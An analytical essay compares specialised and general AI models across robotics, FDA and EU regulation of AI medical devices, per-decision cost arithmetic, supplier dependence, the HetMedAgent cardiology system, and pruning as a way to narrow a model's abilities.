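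The Mercedes-Benz robot's only job was to pick metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the production line needed. 凤凰网科技 reports that Gemini Robotics ER kept track of the overall task while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. Gemini Robotics 2.5 is an adapted general model of the vision-language-action type, which takes in images and instructions and outputs movements.

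The two percentages cannot be used to rank the models, because the tasks, robots and surroundings were all different. Gemini Robotics 2.5 does much worse on some tasks than on others. In Google DeepMind's own tests, it closed a toolbox in 93 per cent of attempts, moved a hanging cup to a table in 75 per cent and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52 per cent, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). The previous model had scored 0, 29 and 0 per cent. Even small differences between tasks can greatly affect the success rate. humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that an earlier model unscrewed a light bulb in 92 per cent of attempts but installed one in only 36 per cent.

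How well a language model controls a robot also depends on how developers connect the two. Researchers at Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they have to drive each joint directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller already trained to move the robot. A general model that controls a humanoid therefore still needs a specialised one to handle its movements. The essay *Robot-Use Agents* adds that language models respond slowly and may be less reliable than established robotic systems in safety-critical work.

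Google DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the Mercedes-Benz figure covers. If the robot succeeded in 48 of 50 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 87 to 99 per cent. With 960 successes in 1,000 attempts, the range would be about 95 to 97 per cent. For GPT-6.2 Astra's 61 successes in 100 episodes, the range is about 51 to 70 per cent, assuming the episodes were independent.

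A success rate of 96 per cent means 40 errors in every 1,000 picks. This may be acceptable if a worker can correct a misplaced bracket in a few seconds, but not if the wrong bracket ends up in a car's brakes. To show an error rate below 1 in 10,000, the robot would have to sort about 30,000 brackets without a mistake, and Mercedes-Benz would have to restart the count whenever Google updated the model.

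## What regulators approve

In the United States, the FDA has to authorise most medical devices that pose more than a low risk, and it authorises a particular product for a stated purpose. The company must test the product on suitable patients or data and state how well it performs. It must also report injuries. The FDA limits later changes, so the company cannot freely replace the device's software whenever a supplier releases a better model. All of these steps are harder when the product is a model that accepts any question.

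### The FDA's list of AI devices

*The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) counted 1,614 devices on the FDA's list in September 2026. Radiology accounts for 1,230 of them, cardiovascular medicine for 154 and neurology for 76. The FDA authorised 65 of the listed devices in 2018 and 335 in 2025. The true total is probably higher, because FDA staff find devices mainly by searching public summaries for AI-related terms, according to the page that hosts the list (FDA, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*).

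About 96 per cent of the devices (1,553) came through the 510(k) procedure, in which the company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market (the predicate) and usually needs no new clinical trial. Another 40 used the De Novo route, which is for new kinds of device with low to moderate risk. Only 21 went through premarket approval, the strictest route, which requires clinical evidence.

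The 510(k) route suits products with a narrow purpose, because a new product must have the same intended use as its predicate. No predicate exists for a product meant to answer any medical question. Clearance through this route is also weak evidence that a product benefits patients. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials, and only three had studies that measured outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

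### Aidoc's eleven findings

On 7 January 2026 the FDA cleared software from the Israeli company Aidoc that looks for urgent problems in CT scans of the chest, abdomen and pelvis. According to the FDA's summary (2026), Aidoc fine-tuned the software from a foundation model and then locked it, so its weights stay the same in use. The software is intended for triage. It alerts radiologists to scans that may show any of 11 named findings, such as appendicitis or a pelvic fracture, so that they can read those scans sooner. It does not move other scans down the queue, and radiologists still read every scan in full. If the software misses a fracture, the patient waits about as long as they would have without it.

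Aidoc made a separate performance claim for each finding. It ran the software on 280 scans per finding, about half of which showed the finding, and compared the results with the judgement of three senior radiologists. At the default setting, sensitivity (the share of true cases that the software flags) ranged from 94.0 to 99.3 per cent. Specificity (the share of negative scans that it leaves unflagged) ranged from 95.7 to 99.3 per cent.

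False alerts add up as the list of findings grows. A scan that shows none of the 11 findings can trigger a false alert for any of them. Based on the published figures, about 24 per cent of such scans would have at least one false alert if the errors were independent. A hospital can choose a stricter setting that lowers this to about 3.5 per cent, but sensitivity for some findings then falls to about 88 per cent. Real errors probably overlap, so the true false-alert rates should be lower. Aidoc advertises about a tenth as many false alerts as the best single-condition tools, but the study in the FDA summary did not make that comparison. A system that reported hundreds of findings would need much higher specificity for each one.

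Aidoc drew its test scans from six US sites and four scanner manufacturers, using different sites or periods than for its training scans. A company can assemble such a sample if it knows which patients hospitals will scan and what the software will look for. A test of an open-ended model has to cover questions as well as patients, and nobody can list the questions in advance. Some diseases are also so rare that a company would struggle to find 140 confirmed cases.

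Aidoc still had to test each finding even though it started from a foundation model. It filed a separate FDA application for four more findings, including a collapsed lung and a large aortic aneurysm. The FDA granted clearance on 26 February 2026, 101 days after receiving the application, according to the database entry *K253578 BriefCase-Triage*. Broad pretraining may make each new detector cheaper to build, but the company still has to collect and label the evidence for it.

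Aidoc is also developing First Read, which drafts radiologists' reports on chest X-rays. The FDA has granted it Breakthrough Device designation, which gives a promising product closer contact with the agency but no permission to sell it (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). Testing First Read is much harder than testing 11 yes-or-no alerts, because a draft report can mention anything visible on an X-ray, and its wording can mislead even when it names the right disease.

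### How UpDoc separates conversation from dosing

The insulin app UpDoc, which the FDA cleared on 23 December 2025 under the number K253281, has a predicate called d-Nav. Patients type their blood sugar readings into d-Nav, and it calculates their next dose of insulin. UpDoc does much the same, but patients can also speak or chat with it. The company's summary, published by the FDA (2025), describes these steps:

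1. A clinician chooses the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target blood sugar, the rule for adjusting the dose and the response to certain symptoms.
2. The patient reports blood sugar, meals, symptoms and doses taken by typing, speaking or chatting.
3. The software computes the next dose from the clinician's settings. By default, it can raise or lower the dose by at most 20 per cent at a time.
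4. The patient receives the instruction. If the patient has reported a symptom that the plan does not cover, the system locks and tells them to seek medical attention.

The FDA decision summary divides the cloud software into a Conversation Service, also called UpDoc Agent, and a Clinical Service. It does not mention a language model or specify which service computes the dose, but it requires that later changes preserve "deterministic insulin dosing logic", meaning that the same inputs always produce the same dose. *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA applications, infers that a language model turns the patient's words into structured data and that the Clinical Service then applies the clinician's rules. This is very likely right, because a clinical algorithm calculates dose changes from the patient's reports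 in one of the patents Innolitics cites, and a language model that chose doses freely would be hard to reconcile with the FDA's requirement.

On this reading, the main danger is that the model records a wrong fact. If a patient says 115 and the app records 150, the algorithm will compute the dose correctly but from the wrong number. The default limit reduces the harm from a single mistake, since a dose of 30 units could change by at most six. The company tested its software, its cybersecurity and whether patients and clinicians could use the app safely. It did no clinical testing for the clearance, and the published summaries give no error rate for the conversation.

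UpDoc's clearance includes a predetermined change control plan, which lists changes the company can make without applying again. UpDoc can add new insulins, languages and sources of blood sugar readings if each change passes tests set in advance. Such tests are simple for a fixed algorithm, because engineers can rerun old cases and require identical answers. A language model may word an answer differently each time, so testers have to decide which differences matter.

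A supplier may also change the underlying model. Innolitics cites a 2024 news report that UpDoc used GPT-4 and several Google models. The FDA's public documents do not name a model or version, and the permitted changes they list do not include replacing the model. A change outside the plan that could significantly affect safety requires a new application.

The government does not seem to count UpDoc as a generative AI device. A health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI but none that was "generative AI-enabled", and Mesko reports the same. But the law firm McGuireWoods notes that UpDoc describes its product as the first cleared software with patient-facing large language models. Both claims could be true if the government counts only devices in which a generative model produces the medical output itself.

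### The FDA's questions about generative AI

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, with 26 questions for the public to answer by 19 October. The paper states that it is not guidance and proposes no change of policy. It leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers.

The FDA suggests rating each software function on two scales, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). The first is how much the software does, from giving general information, to directing someone to act, to acting under supervision or alone. The second is how much harm a wrong output could cause. Advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy rates low on the two scales combined. Advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain rates high, even though both are only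 information, and adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the rating. Riskier functions would need more evidence, regardless of the type of model.

The FDA's approach to testing borrows from how medicine assesses doctors, who qualify without having faced every possible case. A company would first run benchmarks on the finished device to check, for example, whether it recognises emergencies, indicates uncertainty, calculates doses correctly and stays within its purpose when a user tries to use it for something else. Refusing too often would also count as a failure. The company would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. It could run the device silently alongside normal care, have actors play patients or, for some products, carry out a prospective study.

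The comparison with doctors has a weakness. An exam is informative about a doctor partly because people who can answer the questions usually have other abilities that it does not test. Language models do not always have those abilities, and they have made severe errors in realistic cases despite high exam scores. The clinical confirmation therefore matters more than the benchmarks. Lenz (2026) raises an earlier problem in *Regulating a Moving Target*, that the FDA does not discuss how a company should set pass marks for a device whose outputs vary.

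The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Companies might repeat the benchmarks regularly, have independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs and watch for declining performance. Innolitics, a consultancy, strongly favours this because a study before launch covers only one version of the product. It has a commercial interest in lighter requirements before launch, but it is right that no affordable study will reveal every rare failure. Lenz notes that the FDA has suggested such a trade before but has been reluctant to make it.

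Monitoring finds errors only after patients have been exposed to them, so the trade is easier to justify for advice about poison ivy than for software that starts stroke treatment. The monitoring also may not always be done. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at NYU, told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working well, but "that's not always happening".

Many device makers will build on another company's general model. The FDA would still evaluate the finished device, and it asks how a device maker should detect and respond to changes in the model. It also suggests a confidential file in which the developer could describe the model's design, training data and known medical failures. Filing would be voluntary, and a developer with millions of other customers may have little reason to do it.

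Formal rules for generative AI medical devices could take years. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and key guidance came several years later. Covington also notes that the FDA's new paper does not settle which generative AI functions count as medical devices.

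### European and aviation rules

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for models and for the systems built on them. The duties of a system's provider depend largely on the system's "intended purpose", the use the provider specifies in instructions and marketing. AI in a medical device generally counts as high-risk if the device needs an outside assessment. A company that offers another company's general chatbot for a high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties for that use.

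The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, regardless of how customers use the models. Developers must give companies that build on a model information about its abilities and limits, with an exception for some open-source models. The EU thus requires some of the disclosure that the FDA would leave voluntary. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The Act's high-risk rules for AI in products such as medical devices do not yet apply. The Act as adopted set them to start in August 2027, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing that to August 2028 at the latest.

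Aviation has stricter rules about the internal workings of software. US rules for airliners require catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable", which the Federal Aviation Administration interprets as about one in a billion flight hours. No manufacturer could show this by testing alone, so for critical software, engineers also trace the code back to written requirements and show that the tests exercise all of it. They cannot do this for a neural network's weights, because nobody wrote the weights to meet individual requirements.

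This problem affects both a small network trained only on pictures of runways and a large general model. One possible solution is to pair the network with simple conventional software that checks its output and takes over if the aircraft nears a limit. Engineers can then certify the checker by the usual methods. In that design, safety depends mainly on the checker and the fallback, so the breadth of the network's training matters much less.

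### Regression and the sepsis alarm

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI spreads slowly wherever errors have serious consequences. They draw on a review of about 50 uses of prediction in decisions about individuals, such as predicting who is likely to commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most used regression, a decades-old method that adds up a modest number of weighted factors, and none used a transformer. They attribute much of this slowness to safety, because testers find it harder to anticipate how a complex model will behave in new conditions.

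Their example is a tool from Epic, a large supplier of hospital records software, that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had looked accurate in Epic's own tests. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. It missed 67 per cent of patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts in 18 per cent of all stays. Only 12 per cent of those alerts were correct. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, one of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting that a doctor suspected an infection.

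The case is good evidence for outside testing, but it does not show that complexity was to blame. Wong and colleagues describe the tool as a form of logistic regression, which belongs to the family of simple methods that Narayanan and Kapoor describe as the cautious choice. The tool's narrow purpose and simple model did not protect patients from a badly chosen input. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted it before the Michigan team published its results, and caution about complex models did not slow the tool's spread.

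A stronger objection is that people can adopt general models without waiting for approval. Doctors have already asked OpenEvidence tens of millions of questions about treatment. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the agency regulates only a subset of health AI as medical devices. US law exempts some software that advises clinicians if the clinicians can review the basis for its advice themselves. General chatbots that patients consult at home are also outside the FDA's authority.

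Companies design products with these boundaries in mind. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at the firm Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". These tools handle administrative work or help staff follow established guidelines. A pilot scheme called TEMPO lets selected companies sell a device while they collect evidence for a later application. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy through an AI voice agent. Innolitics reports that Limbic's product is already on the US market.

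Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about slow adoption can still hold for automated decisions, such as a score that determines whether someone gets bail. But it is a poor guide to how quickly general models will influence decisions that a person formally makes. When a doctor follows a chatbot's advice on a drug, the chatbot influences a high-stakes decision, and no regulator will have reviewed that use.

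### The advantage of a bounded use

US device rules favour bounded uses over unbounded ones, however broadly the developer trained the model. In its discussion paper, the FDA writes that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices". Aidoc started from a foundation model and UpDoc reportedly uses language models, yet both got clearance through the ordinary 510(k) route. Both had a short list of outputs, a predicate device and a clinician responsible for the treatment.

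A model with narrow abilities still has some practical advantages. Users cannot get a scan classifier to give advice about chemotherapy, so its maker does not have to test for that. A company that trains its own small model also controls when the model changes. If it restricts a general model instead, it has to show that the restrictions hold, and it may need a contract that keeps the supplier from changing the model without notice. A developer may accept this extra work if it can adapt one general model to many cleared functions.

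The rules favour bounded use only for products that need authorisation. A company selling an open-ended medical assistant can try to keep it outside the definition of a medical device, and may reach hundreds of thousands of doctors before a competitor with a bounded product finishes its application.

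## Cost, and systems that combine both kinds

A hospital that may lawfully use either a specialist or a general model still has to pay for the one it picks, and for that system's mistakes. The cost of one decision is roughly

F/q + c + p × H.

F is the fixed cost of building or setting up the system, q is the number of decisions it makes before its owner replaces it, and c is the running cost of each decision. The last term is the error rate, p, multiplied by H, the average harm in dollars from an error.

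### A million decisions at $1,000 an error

Suppose a hospital group expects to make a million decisions, and each error costs $1,000. It can commission a specialized system, trained only on data from the task, for $2 million. That system costs $0.001 per decision to run and errs 2 per cent of the time. A general model costs $50,000 to set up and $0.05 per decision to run, and errs 1.5 per cent of the time. All these figures are invented.

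| Cost per decision | Specialist | General model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost (F/q) | $2.00 | $0.05 |
| Running cost (c) | $0.001 | $0.05 |
| Errors (p × H) | $20.00 | $15.00 |
| Total | $22.00 | $15.10 |

Errors account for more than 90 per cent of the cost of either system. The specialist costs one-fiftieth as much to run, but that saves only five cents per decision. To match the general model's total cost of $15.10 per decision, the specialist would have to cut its error rate to about 1.31 per cent, at which point its errors would cost $13.10 per decision.

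The specialist's cost minus the general model's is

$1,950,000/q − $0.049 + 0.005 × H.

Higher volume alone cannot make the specialist cheaper here, because its extra errors cost $5 per decision even if the fixed cost is negligible. Low stakes alone are not enough either, since with a million decisions at $1 an error, the specialist costs $2.02 per decision and the general model 12 cents. The specialist is cheaper only if an error costs less than $9.80 and the volume is large. With 100 million decisions at $1 an error, which might describe sorting receipts, the specialist costs 4.1 cents per decision and the general model 6.6 cents.

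A more accurate specialist system changes the result when the stakes are high. With an error rate of 1 per cent, it would save about $5 per decision and recover its extra fixed cost after about 390,000 decisions. But a buyer may not be able to tell which system is more accurate. The hospital group would need about 10,800 labelled cases per system to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between error rates of 2 and 1.5 per cent, if it tests the systems on separate cases.

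The formula also treats all errors as equally harmful. If the general model made one additional error in every 10,000 decisions, and that error cost $100,000, its cost per decision would rise by $10, to $25.10, which is more than the specialist's. Ruling out an error this rare takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, so the term that determines which system costs less can be the hardest one to measure.

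### Cheaper models

Developers usually charge for general models by the token, and output tokens cost more than input tokens. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *Why Specialist Models Still Matter* that HetMedAgent, a medical system they built around OpenAI's GPT-4o, used about 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens per case. The table applies those amounts to the GPT-4o price they paid and to prices OpenAI published in 2026. Luna is OpenAI's cheapest line of models, and Astra is its most expensive.

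| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | One decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | $2.50 | $10.00 | 1.0 cent |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, before 30 July 2026 | $1.00 | $6.00 | 0.5 cents |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, from 30 July 2026 | $0.20 | $1.20 | 0.1 cents |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | 0.045 cents |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 | 0.9 cents |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $40.00 | 3.6 cents |

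Reasoning can add a lot to these figures. If GPT-6.2 Astra wrote 5,000 tokens of reasoning before its answer, the decision would cost about 24 cents.

OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), which announced the July price cut, reports that Luna performs roughly as well as the best models of a year earlier at about 6 per cent of their cost per task. This is the seller's own estimate. Prices at the top of the range have risen. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in its family, cost $4 per million input tokens under a promotion, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, cost $10.

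Cheap general models take away the specialist's advantage in running cost. If the two systems in the example were equally accurate, the specialist would pay for itself after 40 million decisions when the general model costs five cents per decision, and after 217 million when it costs one cent. The specialist would never pay for itself against GPT-6 Luna, which costs 0.045 cents per decision compared with the specialist's 0.1 cents.

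A company can also distil a large general model into a small one for a single task. Suppose distillation costs $100,000, and the small model costs $0.001 per decision to run and errs 1.6 per cent of the time. Over a million decisions, if each error costs $1,000, the small model's total cost, including distillation and errors, is $16.10 per decision, a dollar more than the general model's. Over 100 million decisions, if each error costs $1, the total is 1.8 cents per decision, less than half that of the specialist trained from scratch. High-volume, low-stakes work may therefore go to narrow systems distilled from general models.

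Companies may choose a cheaper and less accurate system even when the stakes are high if other people bear most of the harm. For example, an insurer might make 100 million decisions and pay only $10 of the $1,000 that each error costs its customers. Using the student instead of the teacher would save the insurer about $3.9 million, but the 100,000 extra errors would do $100 million of harm.

### GPT-Rosalind and the short life of a specialised model

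Developers of general models also sell specialised versions, and can spread the fixed cost over all their customers. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a life sciences model that the company made by training GPT-5.5 further on biological data. The two models have similar abilities outside biology, so GPT-Rosalind is an adapted general model. It is narrow mainly because only approved organisations may use it.

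OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* (2026) compares it with GPT-5.5 on three of the company's own benchmarks.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-Rosalind | Reduction in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicinal chemistry | 25.1% | 27.5% | 7.2% |
| Genomics and quantitative biology | 20.4% | 21.6% | 31% |
| Help with laboratory protocols | 55.8% | 63.2% | 5.3% |

The gains in accuracy are modest. OpenAI's product page *Rosalind* advertises a 53.7 per cent increase in performance per token in genomics, but most of the increase comes from using fewer tokens. An OpenAI researcher told R&D World that outside experts wrote the grading criteria and GPT-5.5 applied them. OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, so some of the improvement may come from fewer refusals.

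Even a small improvement is worth having if it costs nothing extra. OpenAI charges the same for the later GPT-6 Rosalind as for GPT-6 Astra, and the same for the legal version of GPT-6.2 Astra as for the ordinary one. Its cybersecurity model costs twice as much as GPT-6 Astra. An outside firm selling a specialised model in one of these fields has to compete with a product whose customers pay little or nothing extra for specialisation.

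Some narrow tools remain competitive with general models. OpenAI had GPT-Rosalind-5.5 redesign DNA sequences to bind certain proteins more strongly, using 50 starting sequences for each of 11 proteins. It compared the results with those of Ledidi, a free program that improves a sequence step by step. The model fell well short of beating Ledidi 80 per cent of the time, the threshold OpenAI had set for a significant ability.

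General models are starting to do such work, though. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported laboratory evidence that proteins designed by its general models bind to five different targets. Specialised versions also become outdated quickly. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 on 3 June and the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) on 30 October, less than five months later. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists five models specialised for programming and two for research reports that the company retired in July 2026. It recommended a general GPT-5.6 model as the replacement for each.

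Replacing a system early raises its fixed cost per decision, because q includes only the decisions made before replacement. At a million decisions a year, the specialist with a 1 per cent error rate would recover its extra fixed cost in 4.6 months. If a new general model matches its accuracy after four months, the saving falls to five cents per decision, and recovering the rest would take more than five years.

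Some of the investment keeps its value when that happens. *Depth Over Breadth* (2026), an essay on invoice processing, argues that the best general models are converging and that the lasting advantage is knowledge missing from public data. A company that has collected labelled cases can use them to adapt and test the next general model. It loses mainly what it spent on designing and training its old model.

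### Depending on a supplier

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at scale, so the order shut the models down worldwide, according to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, adds that the order covered some of the Anthropic employees who build and maintain the models. Lawfare called the order the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

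About two weeks later the department let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again, as Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reports. Both models returned on 1 July, according to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) presented the episode as a warning to other countries not to build their future on American AI.

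The interruption lasted 19 days. The hospital group in the example, which makes a million decisions a year, would have made about 52,000 in that time. If staff had to make these by hand at an extra cost of $50 each, the general model's average cost over the year would rise by $2.60, to $17.70, still below the specialist's $22.00. The extra cost would have to reach about $130 per decision before the specialist became cheaper. An emergency service that cannot wait out an interruption needs a tested substitute whatever the average cost.

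Suppliers also retire models for ordinary commercial reasons. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice for a general model but only three for a specialised variant. Aidoc waited 101 days for the FDA to clear four extra findings, so a device maker that needed a new clearance might not get one within three months. Customers who fine-tune a model themselves can lose it too, because their version works only until OpenAI retires the base model. OpenAI stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers in May 2026 and set 23 October 2026 as the end date for customers' fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 and several other models.

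A specialized system that runs on the hospital's own computers avoids these risks, and so does a general model with downloadable weights. When Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-4o in HetMedAgent with the downloadable Llama 3.3, the system's average score fell from 0.798 to 0.776, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### From routing to referral

A buyer can also combine the two kinds of system. A general model can read a patient's history, call on a specialist model to interpret a heart trace, and write a recommendation. HetMedAgent, built at Fudan University in Shanghai, works this way. Its two specialist models are narrow in both training and ability. One summarises reports of echocardiograms (ultrasound scans of the heart) and has 9.7 million parameters. The other interprets images of electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, and has 46.3 million.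 Each learned from about 10,000 expert-labelled examples.

The system handles a case in five steps:

1. Routing: GPT-4o reads the case, works out what the doctor needs to know and selects the specialists that fit the available data.
2. Calling the specialists: they work in parallel, and each returns a written finding with a confidence score, c, based on the probabilities it gave to its own words.
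3. Reconciling disagreement: software measures how much the findings differ in meaning and gives each one a weight.
4. Recommending: GPT-4o receives the patient's history and the weighted findings, and writes out its reasoning and a decision.
5. Referral: if a combined measure of uncertainty exceeds 0.5, the case goes to a clinician for review.

For the third step, another model turns each finding into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity s of two vectors runs from −1 to 1. With two specialists, each one's conflict score is

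δ = 1 − (1 + s)/2,

so identical findings score 0 and opposite ones 1. The weight of a specialist is proportional to c × (1 − δ). But both specialists have the same δ, since each is compared only with the other, and it cancels. The first one's weight is simply

c₁ / (c₁ + c₂).

In the main experiment, the weights depended only on confidence, so disagreement had no effect on them. Disagreement can change the relative weights only if there are at least three specialists, and Wang and colleagues leave systematic tests of that to future work. Weighting the findings still raised the scores by about 2 per cent compared with treating them equally.

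Disagreement affects referral through the uncertainty measure, which averages three numbers: the conflict score, one minus the higher of the two confidence scores, and a measure of how loosely GPT-4o's successive reasoning steps connect. Because only the higher confidence score counts, a high score from the echocardiogram specialist can hide a low one from the ECG specialist.

### HetMedAgent's three tasks

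Wang and colleagues tested the system on 613 cases from 514 heart patients, mainly from one institution. The tasks were to predict whether a patient would be hospitalized with cardiovascular disease within 180 days, whether heart failure would be the cause of such an admission, and whether a future stay would last six days or more. The score measures how reliably the system ranks positive cases above negative ones.

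They compared HetMedAgent with six medical language models and with four systems in which several copies of a language model play different roles and confer. The table includes the best of each group. No clinician helped HetMedAgent in these tests.

| Task | Meditron (medical language model) | MedAgents (conferring language models) | HetMedAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission within 180 days | 0.801 | 0.823 | 0.866 |
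| Heart failure or another cause | 0.723 | 0.751 | 0.801 |
| Stay of six days or more | 0.673 | 0.692 | 0.727 |

A further test measured each specialist's contribution. GPT-4o alone averaged 0.671 over the three tasks. With the echocardiogram specialist it averaged 0.752, with the ECG specialist 0.734, and with both 0.798. This is good evidence that small specialists can improve a general model on data it handles poorly.

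The paper also concludes that the combination beats specialists working alone, but it has much less evidence for this. The two specialists write findings and do not predict admissions, so the researchers never tested them alone on the three tasks. A simple statistical model trained on the patients' measurements and past admissions would have been a useful comparison. The closest comparison is a separate test on 668 chest X-ray cases, in which HetMedAgent scored 0.820 and a specialised network that combines images and text scored 0.783. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer general model might gain less from the specialists.

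### When to call in a person

HetMedAgent referred 114 of the 613 cases (18.6 per cent). It did much better on the cases it kept than on those it referred, so the uncertainty measure picks out difficult cases.

Referral changes the cost formula, because a clinician's time costs far more than the one cent per case that GPT-4o costs in HetMedAgent. If a review costs R dollars and always corrects an error that would cost H dollars, it is worthwhile when the chance of an error exceeds R/H. With reviews at $20 and errors at $1,000, the threshold is 2 per cent. The general model in the invented example errs in 1.5 per cent of all cases, so referring cases at random would lose money, and referral is worthwhile only if the system can identify cases that are riskier than average.

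The same rule implies that a hospital should refer more cases when errors are more harmful. HetMedAgent applies one threshold to all predictions, so it treats a doubtful prediction about length of stay the same as a doubtful one about heart failure. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and propose adjusting the threshold for severity.

Similar arithmetic applies to routing between a small and a large general model. OpenAI suggests having GPT-5.6 Sol plan a programming task and the cheaper Luna carry it out. For the 2,500-token decision above, a company could send everything to GPT-6 Luna first and pass the hardest fifth to GPT-6.2 Astra. This would cut the running cost per decision from 3.6 cents to about 0.8 cents. At $1,000 an error, one extra mistake in 35,000 decisions would cancel the saving, so this kind of routing makes more sense for low-stakes work such as processing receipts than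 for medical decisions.

### Where combined systems fail

A chain of components can be less reliable than any one of them. For example, the router might pick the right specialist 99 per cent of the time, the specialist might be right 98 per cent of the time, and the general model might then draw the right conclusion 98.5 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent and no component corrects another's mistake, all three succeed in 95.6 per cent of cases.

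Confident errors are the most dangerous kind in HetMedAgent. The confidence score measures a specialist model's certainty about its wording, not whether its answer is medically correct. If both specialists are confident, agree with each other and are wrong, the case stays below the threshold for referral to a clinician. The system doesn't learn from these cases because the threshold changes only after a clinician reviews a referred decision. It rises by 0.001 if the clinician accepts the decision and falls by 0.001 if the clinician changes it. The researchers tested this rule using the correct answers in place of a clinician's judgments, but real clinicians are prone to automation bias.

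Information can also be lost between components. HetMedAgent's specialists pass on only text, so the general model may miss a detail in the shape of an ECG if the specialist's finding omits it. GPT-4o receives the weights only as notes in its prompt, so it may not follow them. A hospital that replaces the general model therefore has to test the whole system again, even if the specialists have not changed.

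### Which part dominates

HetMedAgent's general model takes part in every case and writes every recommendation, but the specialist models affect accuracy more than the choice of general model does. Adding them to GPT-4o raised the average score by 0.127, while replacing GPT-4o with the weakest of five alternatives lowered it by only 0.034. The clinician can override any output. In the insulin app UpDoc, by contrast, a fixed algorithm apparently determines each final dose.

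Bargaining power depends on which part of the system is hardest to replace. A hospital could switch HetMedAgent's general model to a rival product with a small loss of accuracy, which limits what any one supplier can charge. The specialist models are small enough for a university group to train, but training them takes thousands of labelled heart records, which belong to hospitals. If a future general model can read ECGs as well as the specialist model, the hospital can drop the specialist and use the same records to check that the replacement is safe.

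## Making a capable model narrow

Most successful specialized language models began as general models, and fine-tuning leaves much of their other abilities in place. A company that wants a medical model with no knowledge of weapons therefore has to remove that knowledge or prevent the model from learning it. It can prune the network, distil one skill into a new network, filter the pretraining data, or train the finished model to forget, which researchers call unlearning.

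### Pruning

Pruning deletes parts of a trained network, such as individual neurons (its processing units), usually with some further training to repair the damage. To choose which neurons to delete, Michaud and colleagues removed each one in turn and measured the change in loss on the task they wanted to keep. The score of neuron g is

s_g = |L(without g) − L(with g)|,

and they deleted the neurons with the lowest scores first. A language model has too many neurons to test this way, so for those they used an estimate,

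ŝ_g = |Σ_i θ_i × ∂L/∂θ_i|,

where the sum runs over the weights θ_i attached to the neuron. One calculation gives the derivatives for the whole network. The estimate matched the true scores only moderately well, because it assumes that the loss keeps changing at the same rate as a weight shrinks to zero.

Pruning can separate two skills only if they use different neurons. Michaud and colleagues tested this on small networks that had learned two unrelated families of parity puzzles. They pruned as many neurons as they could while preserving the first skill, but a little more training often restored part of the second. The skills were entangled, meaning they shared neurons. Ordinary training does not push skills into separate neurons, and a network with more features to represent than neurons has to spread each feature over several. Entanglement varied greatly between training runs.

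A group-sparsity penalty reduced the problem. The researchers trained the networks further on the first family alone and added this term to the loss:

λ × Σ_g √(Σ_i θ_i²)

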